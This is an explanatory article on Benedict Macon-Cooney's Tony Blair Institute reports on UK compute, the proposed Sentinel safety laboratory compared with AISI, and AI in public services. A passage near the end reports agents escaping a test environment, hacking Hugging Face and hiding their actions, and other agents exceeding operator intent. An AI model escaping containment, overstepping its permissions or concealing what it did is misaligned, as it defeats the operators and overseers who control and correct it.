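# Benedict Macon-Cooney on AI, State Reform and UK Technology Strategy

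## Macon-Cooney's career and his plan for national technology capacity

Benedict Macon-Cooney is a former Treasury economist who became chief policy strategist at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a non-profit that publishes policy research and advises governments. Blair founded it after his years as British prime minister. Macon-Cooney's main work there is New National Purpose, a series of reports, begun in February 2023, on putting science and technology at the centre of government. Blair issues the reports jointly with William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party. The first two recommend that the British state own far more computing power, fund far more research and buy new technology much earlier than it does now.

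He started at the Treasury during the 2008 financial crisis and, according to Advertising Week, also became a speechwriter there. He then spent some time in finance, worked on a programme of economic and government reform in a prime minister's office in South East Asia, and worked in the office of President Paul Kagame in Rwanda, according to Air Street Press' speaker profile, *Benedict Macon-Cooney (Tony Blair Institute) to speak at RAAIS 2025*. Some newspapers have called him a former adviser to "prime minister" Blair, but this can hardly refer to Blair's time in office, which ended in 2007, before Macon-Cooney joined the Treasury. Project Syndicate's *Benedict Macon-Cooney* describes him only as an "adviser to Tony Blair".

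As chief policy strategist, he was responsible for all of TBI's policy output, from fiscal policy and health to climate and geopolitics, according to the sustainability publisher edie. He held the title in June 2025. Patrick Loughran, a former Downing Street special adviser who rejoined TBI that year, is responsible for policy as chief global affairs officer, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Patrick Loughran* page.

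### What he argued before ChatGPT

Macon-Cooney (2019), then head of Technology Futures at TBI, set out his starting point in *The State and Technological Revolution*, an essay for the commentary service Project Syndicate. He argued that Britain first responded to the Industrial Revolution with extreme laissez-faire because it protected the landowning aristocracy. In his account, liberals such as Leonard Hobhouse and some of the Labour Party's founders only later built a new social contract around the changes. He thought the politicians of 2019 were also looking backwards, the right towards the nation and the left towards state control. He considered it outdated to ask whether the state was too big or too small, and wanted to know whether it was "agile enough to foster innovation, competition, and broad-based flourishing".

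He called this outlook "conditional optimism" and recommended it to progressive leaders. He discusses AI in only one sentence of the essay, writing that it is coming and that policymakers will have to settle hard questions about data, privacy and regulation. He does not propose a new institution or a sum of money.

In July 2021, Macon-Cooney turned to Britain in particular in *UK must work on its post-Brexit science and technology strategy*, written with Sam Dumitriu, research director of the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network. They argued that the country's standing in the world now depended on technology and innovation. In their view, the Atlantic Charter of 1941 had foreshadowed Britain's relative decline. In a chapter for The Entrepreneurs Network's *Supercharging UK Science and Innovation*, Macon-Cooney and Henry Fingerhut proposed an "Atlas Institute" to draw up a roadmap for scientific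 discovery.

### The February 2023 report

The first New National Purpose report came out on 22 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. It names Blair and Hague but doesn't list staff authors. Speakers' biographies from edie and Air Street Press credit Macon-Cooney with leading the series, though such biographies tend to be generous. In *Re-imagining the state*, he describes the series as "co-led" by Hague and Blair and writes of the programme that "we" set out. Westgarth, who would be one of his co-authors that June, called the paper "our report", and James Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, wrote in *S&T* of "a great team effort". The report's dismissal of "outdated left and right debates" about the size of the state sounds like Macon-Cooney's 2019 essay.

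Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, start from almost 15 years of stagnant productivity and a rising tax burden. They argue that Britain is missing the technological revolution, mostly by comparing it with other countries. Technology companies made up less than 5 per cent of the UK's stock market value, against 11 per cent in Germany and almost a third in the United States. Britain supplied 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. It was good at starting companies but often lost them to foreign buyers, with 44 per cent of UK tech company exits (flotations and acquisitions) between 2011 and 2021 going to overseas investors. This was partly because British pension funds had cut UK shares from half of their assets in 2000 to 4 per cent in 2021. Blair and Hague wanted to merge thousands of small pension schemes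 into funds big enough to back growing firms.

They call their remedy the "strategic state". They expect it to be smaller in scope than today's state and better at delivery, with AI, shared data and digital identity used throughout public services. They also wanted the government to procure its own general-purpose AI from a consortium of British firms and to start a public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. They thought there might be only a few months left for policy to help the country catch up.

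Most of the plan's detail is about who in government makes decisions. The government had just created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Blair and Hague welcomed it but thought it insufficient, because many of the relevant powers lay elsewhere in Whitehall. They proposed a unit across Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, modelled on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with outside experts on its staff and the prime minister's backing. It would set research strategy for the whole of government and remove obstacles for the people running programmes. Experts could also become "executive ministers", accountable to Parliament without taking the usual route of joining the House of Lords.

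Blair and Hague criticise the Treasury, where the programme's leader once worked as an economist. They object that officials without scientific training judge research by rules meant for hospitals and roads. One example is the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, whose five-yearly progress report had grown from five pages to 2,000. They propose giving the main research agencies budgets of seven to ten years and having scientists, some of them from abroad, rather than auditors review the results.

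They wanted Britain to lead comparable countries in public research spending, as a share of GDP, within five years. Each public pound, they wrote, brings in £2.50 of private research money, so the increase would probably pay for itself in time. They concede that this ratio is a national aggregate and does not hold for every investment. A chancellor could not use it to predict what the next billion would bring in, particularly if the money arrived quickly and under lighter controls.

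Some of the money was to pay for "Lovelace Disruptive Innovation Laboratories", which would put scientists and engineers in one place to work on technologies not yet ready for the market. Bell Labs and DeepMind were among the models. The report's note on the laboratories cites an earlier paper by Phillips, so the idea was not originally Macon-Cooney's.

The Advanced Procurement Agency is the most original of the proposals. Through it, government would act as "buyer of first resort" for products too risky for an ordinary department to buy. Programme managers with real discretion would each take one area of public services, run small trials, and help to spread what worked. One might test diagnostic software in a single NHS trust, and another might test an AI tutor in one classroom. The agency would expect some trials to fail, and it would control less than 2 per cent of the procurement budget.

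The plan takes the Vaccine Taskforce as its model, which bought Covid vaccines in advance and at speed after ministers had exempted it from normal process. The taskforce is a strong precedent for buying fast but a weaker one for finding out what to buy, since it knew from the start that it wanted vaccines. Macon-Cooney and his co-authors drew that distinction four months later, when they discussed the government's new AI taskforce.

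### The June 2023 report and its numbers

The second report, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), is about AI alone, and this time the authorship is clear. Macon-Cooney is listed first of four authors, followed by Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, and seven more people are listed as contributors. Stanley worked for Hague, according to the byline of *Post-Brexit UK Needs a Pro-Tech Science Policy* (Phillips, Macon-Cooney and Stanley), so the report was not purely a TBI staff paper. Blair and Hague signed the foreword.

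The four wrote in response to the government's Future of Compute review of March 2023. ("Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI models.) The review had proposed an exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion calculations a second, and a separate AI Research Resource of specialised chips (accelerators) for researchers. The four thought both were too small and the supercomputer would take too long to arrive.

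| | Position in 2023 | What the report asked for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | 3,000 accelerators | 30,000 accelerators |
| Exascale supercomputer | £900 million, ready by 2026 | Exascale capacity within a year, with rented time if necessary |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | About £200 million a year | At least £2 billion a year |
| State investment in AI overall | £200–300 million a year | New money "on the scale of HS2" or Labour's green fund |

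The first row of the table is the tenfold increase mentioned in the foreword. ARIA, a funding agency unusually free to back risky research, would also have grown tenfold. The paper argued against earmarking ARIA's money for AI, because the agency's independence in choosing its programmes was the point of having it, but said its leaders would very likely choose AI anyway.

The last row is the vaguest. The paper uses HS2, the high-speed railway out of London and one of the most expensive projects the British state has taken on, to indicate the scale of spending it wants, but gives no figure. It rules out a jump in the national debt and asks ministers to find the money by reviewing "major spending commitments". It leaves out the hardest part, which is naming a commitment to cut.

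Their most striking claim is that in 2026 the whole British state would have only about as much compute as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022. They cite trend data from Epoch AI, a research group, and an essay by Phillips. Supercomputers are rated by speed, while training runs are measured by their total number of calculations, so the comparison requires a period of time. An exascale machine, which performs 10^18 calculations a second, would perform roughly 3 × 10^25 in a year at full speed. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25. One exascale machine could therefore train something like one GPT-4 a year, which is how the report puts it elsewhere.

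This estimate is rough, but the order of magnitude is right. No training run gets the full rated speed out of its hardware, but exascale ratings count high-precision arithmetic, and AI chips do the lower-precision arithmetic of training several times faster. The machine might well have trained more than one GPT-4 a year, though the paper notes that climate scientists and physicists would also have wanted to use it.

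The growth rate matters more than the comparison. The report assumes that the compute behind leading models doubles about every six months. At that pace it grows 256-fold in four years, so a state that reached GPT-4's level in 2026 would have been nowhere near the frontier. This is also a problem for the report's own remedy, because ten times as many accelerators would match only about 20 months of growth. The report expresses doubt that the trend will fully hold, and it calls for regular reviews of the Research Resource's size and for investment over several decades. Still, at this rate a country has to keep buying hardware to stay near the frontier, and the report never estimates the annual cost.

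The compute was meant for researchers and startups, partly through cloud access to existing models, and not for building a British rival to GPT-4. The state would pay for an open multilingual model that scholars could query cheaply. The paper estimated that training a comparable model would cost £1.5 million. It also proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory for AI safety, so that the state would understand advanced AI well enough to regulate it.

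### What became of the machines

The one-year deadline passed without an exascale computer. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the project, by then planned for Edinburgh, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It said the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. Ministers reversed course in 2025, promising in January to expand the Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 and committing up to £750 million in June to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

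The Research Resource was built in the meantime. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 accelerators. That is well above the 3,000 originally planned but less than a fifth of the number Macon-Cooney and his colleagues wanted. Each chip is faster than those on sale when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the shortfall in computing power is smaller than the shortfall in chips.

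### The objection from AI Now

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, has attacked the thinking behind such plans. It says a decade of talk about an "AI arms race" led British policy "down a blind alley". It argues that governments wanted to rank third in the world behind the United States and China, and judged themselves by startups and citations, without saying what a domestic AI industry was supposed to do for the economy. Britain's ranking also depended heavily on DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014. Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers fell from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent.

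The AI Now Institute mainly criticises the strategy of successive governments. It cites the June 2023 report only in a footnote, alongside documents from the government, the Labour Party and the Alan Turing Institute, as an example of talk about "sovereign capabilities". The two sides also agree on a good deal. Macon-Cooney and colleagues complain of dependence on "a single US-owned and funded entity" (Google DeepMind), and the AI Now Institute attributes part of Britain's decline in compute to low public investment under austerity. The charge that the report's programme has no economic purpose is also not quite fair, since the programme includes a procurement agency, public data sets and a plan to run the electricity grid more efficiently with AI.

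The paper based its compute target on the size of an American company's cluster. It called 3,000 accelerators too few because OpenAI had used ten times as many to train one model, and it asked for 30,000 instead. It did not estimate how many chips British researchers, hospitals or firms could have used.

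## Sentinel and his position on frontier AI safety

The June 2023 report is also the fullest statement on AI safety that carries Macon-Cooney's name. In it, he and his colleagues accepted that many of the companies building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, had behaved very responsibly so far. They doubted that this would last, because competition pushes companies to put other things ahead of safety. They also warned that a company in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and perhaps more powerful than the state. Finally, they argued that government cannot regulate something it "neither understands nor can predict".

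Ignorance in government is the strongest of these reasons for the state to hire its own AI researchers, since competition law or stricter liability might deal with companies that are reckless or too powerful.

The report lists risks including biased hiring software, disinformation and nerve agents designed with AI. The last is the existential risk that systems smarter than humans and "inadequately aligned" (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) could seize ultimate control. The four authors give this risk one sentence and do not estimate its probability. Yet they seem to have taken it seriously, since parts of the laboratory they went on to propose, such as secure containment for dangerous models, would make little sense otherwise.

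### How Sentinel would have worked

The name Sentinel was a placeholder. The laboratory's first objective was to find ways to examine and contain the most capable systems while working out rules for them. Some of its tests would stay secret, because a model trained on the questions could pass without being safe.

The second objective was to keep Britain's and its partners' understanding of AI close to the cutting edge. Sentinel might judge, for example, whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years, and then help coordinate a slowdown. It was to study the frontier but not advance it unless safety improved too. The third objective was to fund kinds of AI that companies neglected. The authors worried that commercial money was all going into large language models, and wanted Sentinel to look for algorithms that people could interpret and control more easily and that might perform as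 well if scaled up. This is in tension with the rule against advancing the frontier, since somebody would have to build a very capable system to find out whether such an algorithm worked.

Companies would at first volunteer their code and other details of their models, perhaps in return for public data. If enough countries backed the scheme, the law could compel companies to share this information. One version would make membership compulsory for AI companies above a certain size. Another would require a company to run Sentinel's evaluations before it sold a powerful model to any participating government. The second version looks more practical because most frontier companies are American. Britain cannot easily regulate their laboratories, but any government can set conditions on what it buys.

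The report sets out four "red lines" and warns that Sentinel would probably fail if it crossed them:

- It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom to strike deals with companies quickly.
- It needed legal freedoms like those of ARIA, the research funding agency.
- A technical expert had to run it, such as the head of a leading industry laboratory.
- It needed tight information security, both to stop dangerous models leaking and to contain dangerous systems.

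The report compares Sentinel's funding with DeepMind's budget, which was about £1 billion a year before its 2023 merger with Google's other main AI laboratory. It says that not funding Sentinel at all would be better than funding it too poorly to matter globally. But DeepMind was building frontier models. A laboratory that tests other people's models needs excellent staff and a good deal of compute, but it does not pay for the largest training runs. The £1 billion is a better guide to the cost of searching for new kinds of AI than to the cost of testing, and the report does not cost the two separately.

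The authors wanted public research partly because government needed advice free of conflicts of interest, yet they suggested recruiting Sentinel's head from the industry it would examine. They recognised the danger of regulatory capture when they proposed year-long staff exchanges between government and the laboratories. To address it, they proposed a code of conduct, which they said must not be onerous.

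Sentinel would loosely resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, and aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have five years, until 2028, to take on that role. Britain would start alone and invite allies to join.

This position rests on the claim that "regulation is research; research is regulation". A car regulator knows roughly what a crash does to a human body and can write a test that stays useful for years. Nobody has a comparable theory of large AI models, and people keep discovering new abilities in existing ones. An AI regulator therefore has to invent ways to measure these models while it writes the rules.

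Later evidence has supported the claim. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Still, some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, don't depend on research into how models work. The Sentinel proposal also said that Britain could not delay regulation, and it called for a regulator alongside Sentinel in the medium term.

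### The taskforce, the AI Council and the Turing Institute

Macon-Cooney and colleagues said that Britain's official advisory bodies had noticed neither the transformer (the design behind modern language models) nor its use in those models until ChatGPT made headlines. They recommended dissolving the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, and listening to younger researchers and the leading companies. They also wanted the head of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had launched in April 2023 with £100 million, to report directly to the prime minister. They proposed that the taskforce spend its first phase looking for problems worth solving, with more money and protection from the Treasury's usual business-case requirements.

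Their harshest recommendation was to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and give the money to Sentinel. They argued that the institute had not kept Britain at the cutting edge and that tight budgets only partly explained this, since EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, and Mila, a Montreal institute, had achieved a lot with little funding. The Turing would keep its work on digital twins, computer models of physical systems.

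In the Turing's defence, the government set it up in 2015 for data science and added AI two years later. Its job was to bring university researchers together, and comparing it with groups that train models leaves out its guidance on AI ethics for public bodies. The complaint about foresight is harder to answer. According to the report, the Turing's latest AI strategy barely mentioned large language models, although the government's own strategy barely mentioned them either.

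The government soon did much of this. It disbanded the AI Council in 2023. Within days of the report, ministers named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce, reporting to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. But the Turing kept its AI work. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told it to concentrate on defence and national security, which the report had not recommended.

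The dates give little reason to think the report caused these changes. The taskforce was already two months old when the report came out, and the report praised it. That same week, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models. Hogarth's appointment must have been in preparation before then, and in the Financial Times that April he had made his own case for government control of the riskiest research. The report may have helped people in government who already wanted a body like AISI.

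### Sentinel and AISI compared

| | Sentinel, as proposed in 2023 | AISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Test and contain advanced AI, advise on rules, look for safer kinds of AI | Test advanced AI and research its risks |
| Legal powers | Advisory at first, regulatory later | None |
| Budget | DeepMind's £1 billion a year as the yardstick | An extra £120 million announced in October |
| Access to models | Voluntary, then possibly compulsory | Voluntary |
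| International role | "Brain" of an international regulator within five years | Technical adviser and host of shared research |

Sentinel and AISI are most alike in their testing. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), AISI's main role is to test new models before and after release, and it was the first state-backed organisation in the world to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest. AISI has done well without legal powers. It was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*).

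But Anthropic was free to refuse. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI is not a regulator. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from AISI's. In Sentinel's terms, AISI is still at the first stage.

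HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the extra money but gives no period for it. The money adds to AISI's existing budget, but even if AISI spent it all in one year, it would be only about an eighth of the DeepMind yardstick. AISI also falls short of some of the other red lines. It sits inside a government department, whereas ARIA has its own Act of Parliament. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors behind the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), came from politics and business rather than from a laboratory. AISI nevertheless has more than a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Its record suggests that the red lines were too strict for a laboratory that mainly tests models, though they may have been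 right for one trying to invent an alternative to large language models, which AISI has not tried to do on any comparable scale.

AISI has influence abroad but no authority. Cavanaugh and Singer credit it with convening more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments. The atomic energy agency's inspectors work under treaties, but no treaty gives AISI or anyone else the right to inspect an AI laboratory.

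### The missing law

Ministers now make the report's argument about expertise. In his October speech, Narayan said that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until Parliament created a four-person inspectorate in 1833. The comparison reflects less well on the government than he intended, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

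Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. It has not brought in a bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by mid-October, according to *Rough notes*. The same month, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

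Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation with duties in proportion to risk in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The government replied to the joint committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November, Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, but he gave no timetable.

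### Compute rules, bans and global principles

The 2023 report proposed using access to public compute as a form of regulation. Researchers who wanted more time on these machines would have faced more outside scrutiny, an idea that came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. This would not have affected the frontier companies, which do not train their models on British public computers. For those companies, Macon-Cooney and his colleagues suggested that cloud providers check the identity of very large customers, as banks do, and that laboratories report any training run as large as GPT-4's. Britain has no frontier AI law requiring either measure.

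They also wanted governments to discuss banning some capabilities outright, such as strategic deception, AI that copies itself like a computer virus, and the use of AI to create biological weapons. They added AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of helping a person do them, and wrote that highly capable agents might be too dangerous to develop at all.

Such agents are now ordinary tools. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament in September, described frontier models that complete long and complex tasks, once set, with little or no human help. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. According to HM Treasury, the government is spending £60 million on a National Cyber Shield that will use agents to defend British networks. A general ban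 would now mean giving up tools that the state is paying for. The report never defined "high-capability", so it is impossible to tell which of today's agents it would have covered.

But the worry behind the proposal was sound. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done, as Rough recounts. Anthropic and AISI also reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The government responded by setting up a team for such emergencies.

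On diplomacy, the authors proposed starting with loose, non-binding principles that every country could accept, including China, because they reasoned that no government wants AI it cannot control. Enforceable standards between the major blocs would follow, along with a UN framework or treaty limited to the most urgent dangers.

Burnham's "Manchester Compact" of November 2026 is close to the first of these steps. He wants the G20 countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

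- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. This is a modest version of the "brain". The guardrails on incidents and independent checks are more specific than the 2023 principles, but the announcement contains no list of possible bans. The resemblance to the 2023 report is poor evidence of borrowing because, as that report noted, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO already had similar principles.

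The two plans differ most in the order of events. The 2023 paper proposed that Britain launch Sentinel at once and let others join, and that it begin regulating at home without waiting for the rest of the world. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, with a British bill to follow at some point, though he has conceded that safeguards may have to start sooner. The wait for agreement could be long if, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, the plan needs both the United States and China on board.

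### Early doubts, and Macon-Cooney's own statements

TBI launched the 2023 report with a panel at London Tech Week, where Macon-Cooney appeared with the Labour MP Darren Jones and the technology investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich agreed that the Turing Institute had failed to deliver but was sceptical about the wider talk of catastrophe. In *AI and the Future of Britain*, his prepared points for the panel published by Air Street Press, he wrote that nobody had shown a path from existing systems to an AI that destroys the world. He suspected that a licensing system would suit companies competing with open-source AI, and he preferred to leave specific harms to existing regulators. The incidents of 2026 weaken his argument about catastrophe but don't refute it, because an agent that breaks out of a test and conceals what it did is a small case of lost control, far short of extinction.

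Blair had signed the report's foreword. In *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, Smith (2023) asked him how the state could enforce the report's proposal to make companies label deepfakes when anyone can run an open-source image generator and edit out a watermark. Blair said he was not sure, but expected strong sanctions for people who broke the rules.

Macon-Cooney has written little about frontier safety as sole author. The main piece is a 2023 essay for OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology. In it he repeated that research and regulation should proceed in tandem, welcomed Hogarth's appointment and said it was too soon for a definitive plan to regulate AI. He criticised the European Union for acting against "risks that are yet to unfold", though the report he had just co-written listed possible bans, most of them aimed at such risks.

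In the essay, he warned of bad actors with powerful tools and, with more feeling, of a technology "confined to the hands of just a few actors", but he didn't mention loss of control. To avoid that concentration, he defended open-source AI, which students and small companies can adapt for themselves, and suggested giving people cloud access to frontier models as a safer way to support it. Cloud access makes misuse easier to stop but does much less to reduce concentration, because the company that runs the model can still change the terms or switch it off. The case for caution about open models has since become stronger, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

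In an article for the newspaper City AM, *AI will produce Britain’s first trillion-pound company*, Macon-Cooney wrote that Britain was showing signs of taking the right approach to AI, but without enough ambition or speed "to reimagine the state". He expected the biggest and fastest gains in the areas voters care about most, such as waiting lists and schools. The OpenUK essay had also leaned towards adoption rather than safety, within months of the Sentinel proposal. His emphasis differs mostly between what he signed with three co-authors and what he wrote alone, rather than over time.

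## Rebuilding public services around AI, and the savings claimed for it

Macon-Cooney expects AI to let government spend less while serving people better. He argued for this in two essays in spring 2024. *Re-imagining the state* calls for a complete rethink of how the state delivers services, though most of it concerns biotechnology and investment. He made the argument about money in City AM, where he wrote that "old debates on tax and spend" keep politicians' ambitions too low. Those debates usually assume that better services cost more, and he thinks AI can change that.

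He expected AI to reduce the cost of government and free public servants "to spend more time serving the people". Both can happen, but the same saved hour can't do both, because the Treasury still pays a caseworker who spends that hour talking to claimants.

The article supports the case with two figures. The Incubator for AI, a team of technologists in central government, aimed to return 3.55 times its spending, and Macon-Cooney wrote that some early tools had returned around 200 times. He named neither the tools nor a source. A cheap tool that saves a lot of staff time could achieve that ratio, but this doesn't show what a whole programme would return. TBI's estimates of the return for the public sector were about 20 to one in May 2024 and nine to one that July, with 1.8 to one over the first five years.

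He also wrote that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, had estimated that AI could automate a third of civil service tasks. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), the NAO was citing an internal analysis by the government's Central Digital and Data Office, and the estimate referred to routine tasks, a qualification Macon-Cooney left out.

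### From a digital identity to a decision

*Governing in the Age of AI* is also the fullest description of the system he has in mind. TBI produced it with Faculty, a company that sells AI to government. The paper lists Macon-Cooney first among eleven contributors, but TBI's press release, *AI could save government £200 billion over five years* (2024), names Alexander Iosad and Tom Westgarth of TBI and David Railton of Faculty as its authors. He may still have helped write it. His City AM article calls this moment seemingly "the most limiting in living memory" to be in government, and nearly the same sentence appears in the May paper and in a TBI report that July.

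A parent applying for help with childcare costs would meet the system roughly like this:

1. She signs in with a digital identity, a reusable electronic credential, so that every department knows it is dealing with the same person.
2. The department handling her claim asks the tax authority whether she earns enough to qualify and less than £100,000. It gets back a yes or a no, and never sees her salary.
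3. A "digital public assistant" on her phone tells her that she qualifies, explains why and asks for anything missing. She decides whether to go ahead.
4. If her case is complicated, AI tools pass it to an official with the right expertise, summarise the rules and suggest a judgement based on similar cases.

Officials would use a shared platform of such tools. Ministers would have a "National Policy Twin", a model of the country on which they could test policies before adopting them.

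An AI system would gain decision-making authority in stages. At first it would run as a "shadow", assessing each case while an official decided it independently. Once it had proved accurate, it would become a "helper", making decisions for an official to sign off. A mature system would be a "co-worker", deciding most cases alone while officials checked a random 10 per cent.

This is a sensible way to introduce a tool, and the first stage would produce useful evidence about accuracy. The last stage is riskier. Suppose a system decides a million cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. Officials checking the sample would find about 1,000 of the 10,000 mistakes. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but the other 9,000 people would have to notice and challenge the mistakes themselves.

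### Privacy, security and exclusion

An assistant that searches a person's records across government could reveal a great deal about her to officials, or to a thief. TBI's main safeguards against this are the yes-or-no exchange in the second step and a log of every use of the data. Departments would keep their own systems instead of moving everything into one database. This arrangement works well for checking eligibility but less well for building the models, because a system that learns from past decisions needs the details of those cases, or synthetic data similar enough to replace them.

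TBI also promises that a named official will answer for every decision, that people can correct their records and reverse mistakes, and that anyone can opt out of automated decisions. But those who opt out would face "a different standard of waiting times", which gives someone waiting on a disability benefit a strong reason not to opt out.

The proposal handles exclusion better than its critics might expect. People could use the assistant in their own language, by voice or at a free kiosk, and it would find benefits for those who struggle with forms. The proposal acknowledges that government sometimes makes claiming difficult on purpose, to hold down demand. Removing that difficulty would cost money. Policy in Practice, a consultancy, estimated in 2024 that about £23 billion a year in benefits and other support went unclaimed.

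The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* (July 2024) estimates the financial gain from digital identity at about £2 billion a year. This comprises £1.25 billion from reduced benefit fraud, £600 million in extra tax and an average of £200 million from better-targeted support in a crisis. The estimate leaves out the cost of extra benefit claims, which would cancel the gain if even a tenth of the unclaimed money were paid out. People entitled to that money ought to get it, but the Treasury would not count the payments as a saving.

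The crisis figure of £200 million a year is cautious by comparison. TBI thinks ministers could have saved at least £10 billion of the £33 billion they spent on energy support in 2022, and the figure allows for only one such crisis every 50 years. But ministers could not have identified poor households from a credential alone, and would have needed linked data on income and energy use.

### Britain's digital identity scheme

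Blair has been interested in the subject since at least 2006, when his government legislated for identity cards and a national register. The coalition government abolished both after 2010. In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a free digital identity that everyone would need by the end of the Parliament to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. TBI's 2024 paper had quoted a survey in which 93 per cent of people were happy to share their data for more proactive services, but people evidently feel differently about a compulsory scheme.

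In January 2026 ministers dropped the requirement to use the new credential but kept the plan for digital right-to-work checks. Cost was also a problem. TBI had estimated that a digital identity would cost about £1 billion to set up and £100 million a year to run, but the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, put the cost of the government's scheme at £1.8 billion over three years.

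Making digital identity voluntary weakens the savings estimate more than the higher cost does. More than half of the gain estimated by the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) comes from catching benefit fraud, and a dishonest claimant is unlikely to volunteer for a stricter check if there is another way to claim. Digital identity could still save honest users a lot of form-filling. TBI is still campaigning for it, and the institute's *Reimagined State* page now includes a piece that cites the Iran war's effect on energy bills as a reason to introduce it.

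### The NHS Data Trust

Macon-Cooney's clearest proposal for the state to earn money from data concerns health records. *Re-imagining the state* proposed an NHS Data Trust that would treat them as "a competitive asset". The NHS would control the trust and own a majority of it, and "trusted external partners" would own the rest. Researchers and companies, including large ones, would apply in one place for access to anonymised data, mostly at national scale.

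Prices would be tiered so that small British firms, charities and universities could afford access. The NHS would get profits reserved for investment in health, and easier or cheaper access to treatments that companies developed from the data. He thought this could raise "significant amounts of capital", but gave no estimate. He also did not say who the partners would be or what share of the profit they would take.

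The essay also proposes personal health accounts in which "each of us own and control our data". This seems hard to reconcile with the trust. If patients really control their records, some will refuse to let a company use them, and a national data set with large gaps is worth less. NHS England closed care.data, a plan to pool GP records, in 2016 after more than a million people opted out. Removing names only partly protects patients, because a few dates and diagnoses can be enough to identify someone.

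The plan to give researchers one place to apply for health data has made some progress, though without the proposed trust. In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service that would provide this.

### Two estimates, seven weeks apart

The Tony Blair Institute calculated the £200 billion in its May paper from public-sector staff costs outside local government, which were £176.2 billion. It multiplied these by a third to get gains of roughly £58 billion a year. It then phased the gains in between 2025 and 2029 and adjusted for inflation, which gave £199.7 billion over five years. The institute estimated the cost at £9.2 billion.

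The one-third figure is the automation estimate that Macon-Cooney attributed to the NAO. The May paper describes AI as improving up to a third of public-sector tasks in one place, replacing at least a third of routine tasks in another, and automating about a third of all tasks in the costing. Only the last justifies taking a third of the whole wage bill, which also pays for nurses and soldiers. TBI also makes a smaller error in the headline, where it describes £40 billion a year as the gain after costs. That is the gain before costs (£199.7 billion over five years), and the gain after costs is £38 billion a year.

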